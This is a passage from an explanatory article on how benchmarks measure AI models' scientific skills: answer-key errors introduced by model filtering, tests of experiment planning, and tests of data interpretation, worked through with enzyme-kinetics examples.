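Suppose authors draft 1,000 questions, and 50 have wrong answer keys. Models give the keyed answer on 80% of the 950 sound questions but only 5% of the faulty ones, because matching a wrong key requires making the author's mistake. The builders then discard every question on which the models match the key. That leaves 190 sound questions and, on average, 47.5 faulty ones. Filtering alone has raised the faulty share from 5% to 47.5/237.5 = 20%.

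The general rule is simplest in odds, the number of faulty items for each sound one:

odds after = odds before × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

Here a is the share of sound items that models pass and b the share of faulty ones. In the example, 1/19 × 0.95/0.20 = 1/4, or one faulty item for every four sound ones. The effect gets worse as models improve, because fewer and fewer sound items survive:

| Sound items that models pass | Sound items left | Faulty items left | Faulty share |
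|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 47.5 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 47.5 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

So a filter that did little harm when models were weak can leave half of a test's questions with wrong answer keys once models are strong. On the set with 20% faulty keys, a model that knew all the science would score only about 80%. A score well above that would be reason to suspect the model had seen the key.

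Reviewers can undo this, but to bring the share of faulty items from 20% back down to 5%, they would need to catch about four in five of them without rejecting any sound ones. Reviewing after the filter at least saves work, since only about 237 items are left to check.

Discarding items that fail a missing-input control has a milder version of the same side effect. Suppose 5% of items have faulty keys, and models without the data match the key on 35% of the sound items and 5% of the faulty ones. Discarding the matched items raises the faulty share from 5% to about 7%. This is a reason to rewrite such items rather than drop them.

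The numbers in the example are invented, but the filter for *Humanity's Last Exam* seems to have been about as severe. Roughly 19% of the logged attempts produced a question for the reviewers, compared with 24% of drafts surviving in the example, though the comparison is loose because one question may account for several attempts. The prizes could also have made things worse. A contributor with a wrong answer key had a better chance of getting past the models than one with a correct key, and neither had much reason to look for mistakes afterwards.

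### What auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam

After release, Scale AI, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, offered a bounty to anyone who reported a significant error. The organisers removed and replaced the flagged questions and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

A few months later, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that an agent called Crow and independent experts compared the answers to 321 questions with peer-reviewed papers. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of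 "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail, and released a smaller, vetted set.

One of the disputed questions asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it. The key can be defended because oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but a question whose answer depends on which convention one adopts isn't a good test of chemistry.

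In response, the organisers ran their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. They argued that this is normal for questions at this level, since physicians also disagree about complicated cases. They also showed that flagging an item whenever a single reviewer dissented raised the rate on the health-focused questions from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

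This explains a good part of the gap between the two numbers. It is less convincing as a defence of the benchmark, because the questions were supposed to have one unambiguous answer. Experts may well disagree on 18% of hard medical questions, but questions they disagree on shouldn't be marked as having a single correct answer.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. It was a project of Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the explanation separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided on each question and accepted 668 unchanged. Where a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which produced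 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for instance because experts couldn't agree or the question needed a specialist the team didn't have.

The 27% figure doesn't measure the share of correct keys, because an uncertain item may be sound and some of the 19 defect types, such as superfluous steps in the explanation, don't affect the answer. The change in scores is a better guide. Eight models gained an average of 7–10 percentage points on the corrected test, and 30–40 points on items where the original problem or key was wrong. If nearly all of the gain came from those items, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test, which is close to the estimates by FutureHouse and the organisers.

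The higher scores don't prove that the corrections are right, though. Models helped to find the suspicious answer keys and generated some of the proposed corrections. If the new keys shifted towards the models' answers, scores would rise even where the models were wrong. Experts made the final decision, which limits this risk, but they had already seen the models' answers.

### The correction of FrontierMath

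Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard mathematics problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check the flags. The corrected version appeared in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The collection had contained 350 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the update affected 42% of them. This is more than the review had flagged, perhaps because the human reviewers found further errors or because the later figure includes less serious ones.

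backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Someone using the old version to choose between two models would probably have made the same choice, but they would have overestimated how much mathematics was still beyond the models.

An error rate like this can arise without a model filter, because hard questions are hard to check. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, so checking one properly takes about as much work as solving it. The difficulty of checking could also account for some of the errors in *Humanity's Last Exam*. To measure how much the filter adds, builders would have to audit a random sample of drafts before filtering and compare its error rate with that of the questions that pass the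 filter.

Error rates also depend on who does the audit. OpenAI had both AI agents and software developers review SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 27.4% of the tasks faulty, while five developers who looked at the same cases found 34.1%. The two reviews agreed on 74% of cases. So a difference of a few points between two audits of a science test doesn't mean that either was careless.

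### Do hard items measure science or the models' weaknesses?

Even if every answer key is correct, filtering keeps the questions that the filtering models happened to get wrong. Critics object that the result is a collection of those models' quirks. *Humanity's Last Exam* lends some support to this objection, since its rules allowed questions on trivia and local customs. To answer one published question, a model must know how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that fails it lacks a fact, which is almost no evidence about whether it could help a chemist with an inhibitor.

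Chance also affects which questions pass the filter. A model that would solve a question half the time can fail it during filtering, so the question is kept, and may well solve it on the next attempt. Phan and colleagues saw this in their results and warned that small gains in scores close to zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) acknowledges that *FrontierScience* is probably somewhat biased against OpenAI's own models, because its builders used them to filter the questions. GPT-5.2 still came first on the short-answer problems, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its real lead may have been larger, but we can't tell from the published scores.

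Still, the objection is too strong if it rules out any selection for difficulty, because a test that every leading model passes no longer separates them, as has happened with GPQA Diamond. The splicing item from *FrontierScience* is about the speed of RNA polymerase whichever models fail it. Whether an item tests science depends mostly on how its author wrote it, while the filter determines which items remain and how fair the comparison is.

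An author can avoid much of the problem by designing items to be difficult. In the enzyme item, lowering the top substrate concentration from 380 to 40 µM brings the two possible rates closer together, from 86.4 and 47.5 to 40 and 33.3. With realistic measurement noise, the solver then has to decide whether the difference is meaningful. This makes the item harder for both people and models, and the simulator still supplies the answer key, as long as the data are good enough to decide the question. Authors who work from published experiments can't adjust difficulty this way, but they can set aside a random sample of unfiltered items and report scores on both sets, so that readers can see how much of the difficulty comes from the filter.

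## How can experiment planning be tested?

In the enzyme item, the model saw four rates that had been chosen for it. In a laboratory, the chemist chooses which rates to measure, and a bad choice can leave the mechanism undecided however carefully anyone analyses the results. Evaluators test planning with written and interactive tasks. In a written task, the model finds a fault in a plan or writes its own, and a person or program marks the text. In an interactive task, the model chooses an experiment, a simulator returns the result, and the model uses it to choose the next experiment.

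### Written tasks

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 tasks from biology research. Most are about finding and reading information, but two groups are about experiments.

For each of 125 tasks, biologists took a laboratory protocol and planted an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The model is told what went wrong and has to find the cause. It is asked to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes, and a long enough list would probably include the right one. Many of the protocols came from public collections, so a model that remembers the published version could notice the change without understanding why it matters. Some protocols were unpublished, so evaluators could check for this by comparing scores on the two kinds.

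In another 14 tasks, the model plans a complete molecular cloning experiment, in which biologists join pieces of DNA into a new molecule. It selects the DNA parts and enzymes and writes the steps in a simple formal language. A program then simulates the plan to check whether it works. Simulation is better than comparing the plan with a reference answer, since several different plans may be valid. But each of the 14 tasks counts for about seven percentage points of the score, so small differences between models mean little.

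Models scored 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* than on its predecessor, on the kinds of task the two share. This drop doesn't measure planning in particular. The old version was multiple choice, while the new one requires open answers and often requires the model to find its own sources. Models had already passed the human score on the old cloning questions. On the new cloning tasks, Laurent and colleagues found that tools such as code execution raised scores substantially and evened out the differences between models.

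Both groups of tasks have a known goal, a procedure that works. The chemist with the inhibitor instead needs a discriminating experiment, one whose expected result differs between the competing hypotheses.

### How much can an experiment tell?

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, traces the idea of choosing experiments this way to a 1956 paper by Lindley. The calculation starts with the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty:

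H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis, and the sum runs over all of them. If the chemist thinks competitive and noncompetitive inhibition equally likely, H is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Once the chemist is sure, H is 0. The expected information gain is then

EIG = H before the experiment − average H after it

Suppose the chemist knows that Vmax is 100, Km is 50 µM and the inhibitor concentration equals Ki, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The only thing left to choose is the substrate concentration:

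| Substrate | Rate if competitive | Rate if noncompetitive | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µM | 4.76 | 4.55 | about 0.01 bit |
| 18 µM | 15.3 | 13.2 | about 0.5 bit |
| 50 µM | 33.3 | 25.0 | nearly 1 bit |
| 5,000 µM | 98.0 | 49.5 | nearly 1 bit |

At 5 µM, the noise is almost five times as large as the difference between the predictions. Even a measured rate of exactly 4.76 would raise the probability of competitive inhibition only from 50% to 50.6%. The chemist would have to make this measurement 87 times to learn as much as from one measurement at 18 µM. A single measurement is enough to show which prediction is right at 5,000 µM, and also at 50 µM, where the gap of 8 units is large compared with the noise.

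*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's choice of experiment by its regret, which is how far the experiment's expected information gain falls short of the best among 100 randomly chosen experiments. In the enzyme example, a model that chose 5 µM would have a regret of about 0.99 bit if the random experiments included a good one. Because the score uses expected gain, it doesn't depend on luck with the noise.

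Such a score can still reward a shortcut. A model that always picks the highest concentration on offer gets full marks in the table. To catch it, an author can write a twin item in which the chemist has to distinguish noncompetitive from uncompetitive inhibition. An uncompetitive inhibitor binds only to enzyme that already carries substrate:

v = Vmax·S / (Km + S(1 + I/Ki))

At 5,000 µM, the two mechanisms now predict 49.5 and 49.8, and the expected gain falls to about 0.01 bit. At 50 µM they predict 25.0 and 33.3, so a moderate concentration is the right choice. To do well on both items, a model has to work out what each mechanism predicts or know the result from a textbook.

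The table also depends on knowing Ki. Without it, a rate of 98 at 5,000 µM could come from a noncompetitive inhibitor that barely binds. The measurement at 5 µM helps here because the rate without inhibitor would be 9.1, so a rate near 4.7 means that I is roughly equal to Ki under either mechanism. The competitive equation then predicts a rate of about 98 at 5,000 µM, and the noncompetitive one predicts about 50. Together, the two measurements identify the mechanism, although the one at 5 µM barely distinguishes between the mechanisms by itself. A grader who scores each experiment separately would therefore mark down a sensible first step, so it is safer to score the whole plan.

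### Twenty mechanisms and five experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) uses a larger version of the chemist's problem. Each of 200 simulated reactions follows one of 20 mechanisms, which differ, for instance, in whether the catalyst has to be activated first, forms pairs or gradually stops working. The model has the full list of mechanisms, and in each of five rounds it chooses the starting concentrations of substrate, product and catalyst. The simulator runs the reaction and records noisy concentrations at six time points. A program then fits all 20 mechanisms to the data collected so far and gives the model the quality of each fit.

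A run succeeds if the true mechanism has the best fit after the fifth round. The model never receives the measured concentrations, and any conclusion it draws about the mechanism doesn't affect the result, so the score mostly measures how well it chose the experiments. The benchmark tests little of the interpretation a chemist would have to do, since the fitting program does most of it.

The two baselines use no language model. One spreads its five experiments as evenly as possible over the allowed concentrations, regardless of the results. The other, Bayesian optimisation, uses the results so far to estimate which conditions would leave the least uncertainty about the mechanism. Guessing the mechanism at random would succeed 5% of the time.

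| Who or what chose the experiments | True mechanism fits best |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Evenly spread experiments | 46.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The raw percentages would be misleading without the even spread for comparison. GPT-5.4 finds the right mechanism among 20 almost half the time, but the even spread, which ignores the chemistry, does equally well. With 200 reactions, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 14.5 points over the even spread is probably real, but Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 5.5 points could be due to chance.

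Bayesian optimisation was not a strong baseline under these conditions, so beating it is less impressive than it seems. The method took its first two experiments from an evenly spread plan and chose only three more, with very few results to learn from. It also did worse than the evenly spread plan.

A more demanding test compares the language models with a program that can simulate the candidate mechanisms. After each round, the program takes the best-fitting version of every mechanism, simulates 100 possible experiments and picks the one with the highest approximate expected information gain. It scored higher than every language model. The program treats the fitted constants as exact, much as the enzyme table treats Ki as known. Kuroki and colleagues therefore don't regard its score as an upper limit, and a program that allowed for uncertain constants might do better.

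A laboratory that already has a list of candidate mechanisms and a simulator for them might do best to let a program choose the experiments. In a system Murphy designed this way, the language model only proposes possible mechanisms, and a calculation picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most.

### Where weaker agents fail

A success rate doesn't show which part of the planning went wrong. Kuroki and colleagues therefore used two of their ten agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, as judges as well. The judges read 120 pieces of written reasoning from each agent, though neither judge's marks for its own reasoning counted, and they marked four steps from 0 to 2:

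- Belief update: does the agent keep the mechanisms that fit the data and drop the others?
- Hypothesis discrimination: does it identify how the remaining mechanisms differ?
- Discriminative experiment design: does its proposed experiment target that difference?
- Predictive reasoning: does it state what each mechanism would lead it to observe?

Nearly all agents did well on belief update, and most did well on hypothesis discrimination. The weaker agents lost marks on designing the experiment and predicting its results.

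Two agents working on the same kind of reaction illustrate the difference. Both had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. In some, the catalyst has to be activated, while in another it must first bind a second substrate molecule. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed an experiment with very little substrate. If a second molecule was necessary, the reaction should slow sharply or stall, and otherwise it should continue. Mistral Large 3 correctly noted that activation might be reversible or irreversible, but then proposed adding some product to see whether the system would "reset". Product has no direct connection with whether activation is reversible, and the agent didn't say what measurements it expected in either case.

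Among the ten agents, those that scored higher on experiment design also tended to do better on the task. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means that both measures put the agents in the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between predictive reasoning and task success was 0.74. These results don't show that poor design causes the failures, because there were only ten agents and stronger models tend to be better at most things.

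The correlation also depends on whether the judges can recognise a good design. Two chemistry researchers from the same laboratory as the study's authors marked 60 pieces of reasoning without knowing which agent had written them or how the judges had marked them. On predictive reasoning, their rankings of the agents correlated with the judges' at 0.86 and 0.92, about as well as with each other's. On experiment design, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.82, and the confidence interval for the lower one includes zero. The two researchers' rankings correlated with each other at only 0.60. In the sample used to check extreme marks, no design got a 0 from both judges, so we don't know whether they would recognise a very bad one. The finding about experiment design is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the finding about predictions.

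### Can better-sounding plans be worse?

Kuroki and colleagues instructed nine of the agents to carry out each of the four steps, which might help if weaker agents fail because they skip some. Scores for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but success on the task changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points. Seven of the nine changes in task success were negative, and all nine were small enough that they could be due to chance.

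An agent can evidently write sharper predictions without choosing more informative experiments. The judges are given only the reasoning, not a measure of how informative the proposed experiment turned out to be. Automatic judges of solution hacking had a similar problem and sometimes accepted text that only looked like a derivation. An evaluator who scores plans by reading them should therefore also run them, at least in a simulator, and check that higher-scoring plans tend to produce more informative experiments.

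The study also includes something close to a missing-input control. The two Gemini models repeated the task with the mechanisms replaced by the labels M1 to M20. They still learned how well each label fitted the data, but not what it stood for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, below that of the even spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 61.0% to 60.5%.

The most successful agent apparently didn't need to know which mechanisms it was trying to distinguish. It may have relied on the fitting results and on general knowledge of reactions, for example that varying the amount of catalyst is usually informative. That is a useful skill, and the agent still beat the even spread by 14 points. But the result weakens the claim that the agent succeeds by reasoning from specific hypotheses to specific experiments, even though its written reasoning on the original task looks as if it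 did. Kuroki and colleagues caution that the agent may have switched to another strategy when the definitions disappeared, so a similar score doesn't prove that the definitions hadn't helped it before.

### When nobody supplies the hypotheses

In this benchmark, the true mechanism is always on the list. A chemist may have to consider mechanisms that nobody has listed yet. If two hypotheses are both wrong, even perfectly chosen experiments will only show which one fits better.

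*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) contains a more open-ended test, with 57 simulated enzyme reactions (and a separate set on gene networks). The model controls seven conditions, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of substrate and inhibitor. It has to find the equation for the reaction rate without knowing the equation's form or which conditions matter. Different equations can give the same rate over part of the range, so a good plan often has to vary one condition while holding the others fixed.

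Murphy gives examples of results after 15 experiments. For a reaction that combines competitive inhibition with a temperature dependence, the method from *LLM-AutoSciLab* produced an equation in which the rate grows with the 26th power of temperature, and its predictions for new conditions were far off. Murphy's own system found the correct equation multiplied by three unnecessary factors, but its predictions were good enough to pass. On another reaction, the *LLM-AutoSciLab* method passed and Murphy's system failed. These examples are too few to rank the methods.

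The unnecessary factors show that an equation can pass a prediction test while containing parts that don't belong. Murphy accepts this weakness because different mechanisms sometimes predict the same results for every experiment one could run, so no test could tell them apart. He also has the same language model predict new results using data from experiments it chose itself and data from experiments the calculation chose. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the planning, and evaluators could use the same comparison elsewhere.

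*BoxingGym* has ten simulated environments, including the spread of a disease and the growth of sea mammals. After running ten experiments, a model explains its findings in a short text, and a second model that hasn't seen the experiments makes predictions from the explanation. This tests whether the first model has learned something it can pass on. The second model's predictions were worse than those of the model that had done the experiments.

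The models Gandhi and colleagues tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but two of the observations could still matter for people designing tests. Models often did better when the instructions didn't say what the numbers stood for. In some cases this was because models that were told the subject started from a strong assumption about it and kept it despite the data. Qwen-32B predicted well in some environments although it had chosen relatively uninformative experiments, so good predictions alone don't prove good planning. The environments also ignore the resources an experiment would use, so they can't test whether a model would choose a measurement that uses fewer resources over one that uses more and is no more informative.

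### When to stop

A planner also has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tested this with the card game Eleusis. The model has to discover a secret rule, such as "only red cards", by playing one card per turn and learning whether the rule allows it. The model has up to 30 turns and can guess the rule on any of them. It loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess.

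If p is the chance that the model's current idea is right, guessing now saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Guessing pays off when

p − 2(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 2/3

In the laboratory with the two-day experiment, the threshold for stopping was 90%, because a mistake was ten times as bad as having to run the check. A model well suited to the card game would stop too early in that laboratory unless it adjusts to the stakes.

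GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of its rounds, the highest share of any model, but came only fifth in points. On average, it gave its answer 4.6 turns after it had the right rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 answered too early and made many wrong guesses. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0. A test that scored only whether the model found the rule would have ranked GPT-5.2 Pro first.

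Most models reported far too much confidence in their ideas. When they reported 80%, they were often right only about 20% of the time. They partly compensated by guessing only once they reported 80% or 90%. Hugging Face didn't examine how informative the chosen cards were, so the results are better evidence of when models stop than of how they experiment. It also didn't compare the models with humans, and the models all date from 2025.

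### What a simulator leaves out

Substrate at 5,000 µM always dissolves in a simulator, but it may not in a real tube, and too much substrate slows some enzymes down. The chemist could then mistake a competitive inhibitor for a noncompetitive one. The measurement at 50 µM would have avoided that risk and lost almost no information, but a score based only on the two equations doesn't reward the safer choice. Kuroki et al. and Laurent et al. both acknowledge that their benchmarks don't cover bench work.

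Running a model's protocol in a laboratory would test these practical details, provided the people running it follow the text. An experienced technician who notices a missing buffer or an impossible temperature will tend to fix it, and the model then gets credit for the technician's knowledge. Evaluators would need to log every correction. They would also need an expert's protocol for comparison, technicians who don't know which protocol came from the model, and several repeats of each, since one failed run may only be due to a bad batch of enzyme.

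A successful run shows that the procedure works, but evaluators would still have to judge separately whether the experiment was worth doing. For example, a model could write flawless instructions for measuring the rate at 5 µM.

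## How can data interpretation be tested?

Once the measurements are in, the chemist has to work out what they show. Giving a model the data from a published study and checking whether it reaches the paper's conclusion doesn't reliably test this skill. The model may have read the paper during training, in which case it can give the conclusion without looking at the data. Another competent team might also interpret the same data differently.

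Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) uses metformin, a diabetes drug that helps some patients and not others, to show why a published finding can make a poor answer key. In 2011, researchers reported a genetic variant that predicts who responds to the drug. A year later, other researchers tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no effect. A pooled analysis of five cohorts then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. A benchmark that used the 2011 result as its answer key would have marked a model wrong for giving the later and probably better estimate.

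### What a revision of BixBench changed

BixBench tests AI agents with short questions about real biological datasets, using answer keys drawn from analyses by individual scientists. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), by the company Phylo, reports that many of the agents' failures came from flaws in the questions or answer keys. Agents did make real mistakes, such as confusing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. But some questions were incomplete, for instance because they left unclear whether "benign" includes "likely benign". Some answer keys were also wrong. One reference analysis had used DESeq2, a program that requires raw counts, on already normalised data.

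With the help of domain experts, Phylo put together a set of 50 questions. It dropped some faulty questions, reworded others and corrected keys.

| Agent | Full BixBench | Phylo's 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% |

Phylo is probably right that faulty questions had lowered the scores, but the table doesn't show by how much. The 50 questions are a sample, and a fairer comparison would give the agents the same questions in their original form. Phylo also makes Biomni Lab, which gained the most, and a company that looks for faulty answer keys by studying failures is more likely to find the ones that hurt its own agent. However, Edison's agent gained nearly as much.

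### Asking how the samples were made

For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic had experts write 99 questions about facts that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. A model might have to say which organ some cells came from, which gene the experimenters had switched off, or which of several samples came from the mother of another sample's donor. The experimenters know the answer either because they prepared the samples or because a separate test established it, such as a PCR test identifying the virus in a patient. The model can use any method, and only its final answer is graded. Each expert also had to submit a worked analysis showing that the data contain the signal needed to answer the question.

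Up to five experts tried each question, and for 76 questions at least one expert succeeded. Anthropic removed four of the unsolved questions as faulty, which left 23. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions that experts had solved and 23.5% on the 23 that they had not. The newer Claude Mythos Preview reached 30% on those 23.

As Anthropic says, recent models outperform panels of five experts on some of the hard questions. But those 23 questions were selected because no expert solved them, so a single correct answer is enough to beat the experts. On the full set, 77% of the questions were solved by at least one expert, while an average attempt by Opus 4.6 solved about 65%. This comparison favours the experts, who had several attempts between them. A comparison with the average expert working alone would be more useful.

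Each model tried every question five times, so Anthropic could also check how reliable the successes were. Of the expert-solved questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right four or five times. Of the other 23 questions, it got 44% of those it ever solved right four or five times, and another 44% only once or twice. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of the successes on these harder questions were lucky. But the percentages imply that Opus 4.6 solved only nine of the 23 at least once, so this interpretation is based on four questions solved reliably and four solved rarely.

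*CompBioBench v1* (2026) also avoids published conclusions. Its 100 tasks use synthetic data and real datasets with sample descriptions removed or scrambled. In both benchmarks, a correct answer shows that the model found a signal in messy data. A scientist also has to judge whether the data support a claim, such as that a drug works, and asking which organ some cells came from doesn't test that.

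### Planting the effect and the faults

An author who simulates a dataset can plant both an effect and the faults that hide it. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 103 genetics problems built this way. In one, the model has to estimate how much a gene variant raises LDL cholesterol, using data on 520 people invited to a blood test. Some of them take statins, which lower the measured values. People with high cholesterol were more likely to turn up for the test, and two of the 60 candidate variants have faulty measurements. A small separate table gives untreated cholesterol values for 100 of the people who came, so the model can correct for the statins. The prompt includes no instruction to correct for any of these problems. If the model corrects for all of them, it finds that variant 42 raises LDL cholesterol by 9.96 mg/dL per copy.

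Li and Ho's answer key is the best estimate the data allow, not the value that went into the simulator, because random variation would keep even a perfect analysis from recovering that value exactly. They ran plausible wrong analyses, such as ones that skip a correction, to make sure these analyses miss the key by a clear margin. They also required that any reasonable cut-off for discarding bad data lead to the same answer.

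GPT-5.5 solved 25.0% of the problems. In most of the failures that Li and Ho read, the model had identified the fault but hadn't adjusted its analysis. For the follow-up, *GeneBench Pro*, outside experts reviewed 82 of 129 problems, and the builders then redesigned those whose data didn't sufficiently determine the answer. So even an author who controls every number can write a question with more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the *GeneBench Pro* problems.

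### Which inferences do models get right?

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, sorted questions about data by the kind of claim the answer makes. Their benchmark, SDABench, has 6,000 questions about 50 simulated datasets and 527 about real ones. Each question comes in an open version and a version with four options. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score on the open versions of the simulated test questions:

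| Type | What the model has to do | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Summarise the measurements | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | Judge whether a pattern holds beyond the sample | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Exploratory | Find patterns worth testing | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Causal | Estimate what an intervention would change | 52.8% | 40.8% |
| Mechanistic | Explain the process behind the data | 47.0% | 83.0% |
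| Predictive | Estimate unmeasured values | 34.5% | 58.3% |

GPT-5.4 was good at describing data and much worse at every kind of claim that goes beyond the data. The gap between its scores with and without answer options was largest for mechanisms, so it can often recognise the right mechanism in a list when it can't construct it. On exploratory and causal questions, it did worse with the options, even though guessing alone would earn 25%. The builders made most of the wrong options by changing a variable or a step in the correct calculation, and Shi and colleagues suspect that such options lead models into superficial matching.

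The stronger models usually picked the right variables. Their most common error was applying an unsuitable method on predictive questions and misjudging how the variables were related on mechanistic questions.

The low scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with this benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, scored 5.0% on the open questions. After training on other questions from the same collection, it scored 53.1%, about five points behind GPT-5.4. It seems more likely that the model learned what kind of answer these question templates require than that it became almost as good at science as a leading model. Even after training, it did far better on descriptive questions than on the other types, so the gap between describing data and drawing conclusions from it is probably real.

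On the real datasets, models had an extra advantage on mechanistic questions because the columns had standard names that appeared in their training data. A model can guess much of the mechanism from column names like "substrate", "inhibitor" and "rate" without reading any of the numbers. Evaluators can check for this by renaming the columns A, B and C.

### From a measurement to a claim

A conclusion about a mechanism usually depends on several steps. In the earlier enzyme item, the chemist goes from the rates to Km and Vmax, then to an equation, and finally to the claim that the inhibitor occupies the active site. A model can state that claim correctly without having done the earlier steps.

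*BioPhys-Bridge* (Xu, 2026) divides each of 500 cases from biophysics papers into a chain that runs from evidence to a measured value, a physical model, a biological mechanism and a decision about what to do next. For each task, an AI model receives 48 extracts from the paper and has to answer a question and cite the extracts that support its answer. Xu withholds the equations and mechanisms recorded for the case because they can give away the answer.

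The main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are in the key, with recall, the share of the key that the model cites:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the key lists two extracts and a model cites three, one of them correctly, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. A simple program that cites the three extracts whose wording best matches the task scored 0.188 on average. The best model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, scored 0.360. It did best on derivations, scoring 0.475, but scored only 0.216 when it had to propose the next experiment, not far above the simple program's 0.173.

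The ranking of models depends heavily on whether they followed the output format. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 0.111, less than the simple program did, but 127 of its 154 replies contained no readable citations. Its average on the other 27 works out to about 0.63, though those tasks may have been easier.

The benchmark's records cover the whole chain, but the F1 score only measures whether the model found the right evidence, so a model that cites the correct table but infers the wrong mechanism from it still gets full marks for its citations. Xu also measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, but considers this a rough check and wants future versions to have experts score mechanisms and the use of physical models.

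### Four controls on one small dataset

Suppose the chemist tests a new substance over two days, with a different batch of enzyme each day. The model has to say whether the substance is a competitive inhibitor, a noncompetitive inhibitor or not an inhibitor at all, or whether the data don't decide. This invented item has three versions:

| | Original | Batch effect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
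| Day 1, no substance, 20 µM substrate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 1, no substance, 380 µM | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Day 2, no substance, 20 µM | 50 | 25 | not measured |
| Day 2, no substance, 380 µM | 95 | 47.5 | not measured |
| Day 2, with substance, 20 µM | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Day 2, with substance, 380 µM | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Answer key | Noncompetitive | Not an inhibitor | Data don't decide |

In the original, the substance halves the rate at both concentrations, as a noncompetitive inhibitor would.

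The second version plants a **batch effect**, a difference that comes from when or how someone made the measurements. The enzyme is only half as active on day 2, and the substance does nothing. This catches a model that compares the treated tubes with the wrong controls. If it uses the day 1 controls, the rates appear to halve. If it averages the controls from both days, both rates appear to fall by a third. Either way, it answers "noncompetitive".

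**Tests should include cases that the data can't decide.** Without the day 2 controls, these rates could come from either a noncompetitive inhibitor or a harmless substance tested on weak enzyme. A model that always names a mechanism would fail this item. A very good answer would add that the data are evidence against competitive inhibition and ask for the missing controls. As with the unsolvable mathematics problems, evaluators have to mix such cases with ones that the data do decide.

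A missing-input control withholds the data, in this case the rates, to detect whether a model relies on the question's wording or its memory of a published result. If the question names a real substance, the name alone might be enough for the model to recall the result.

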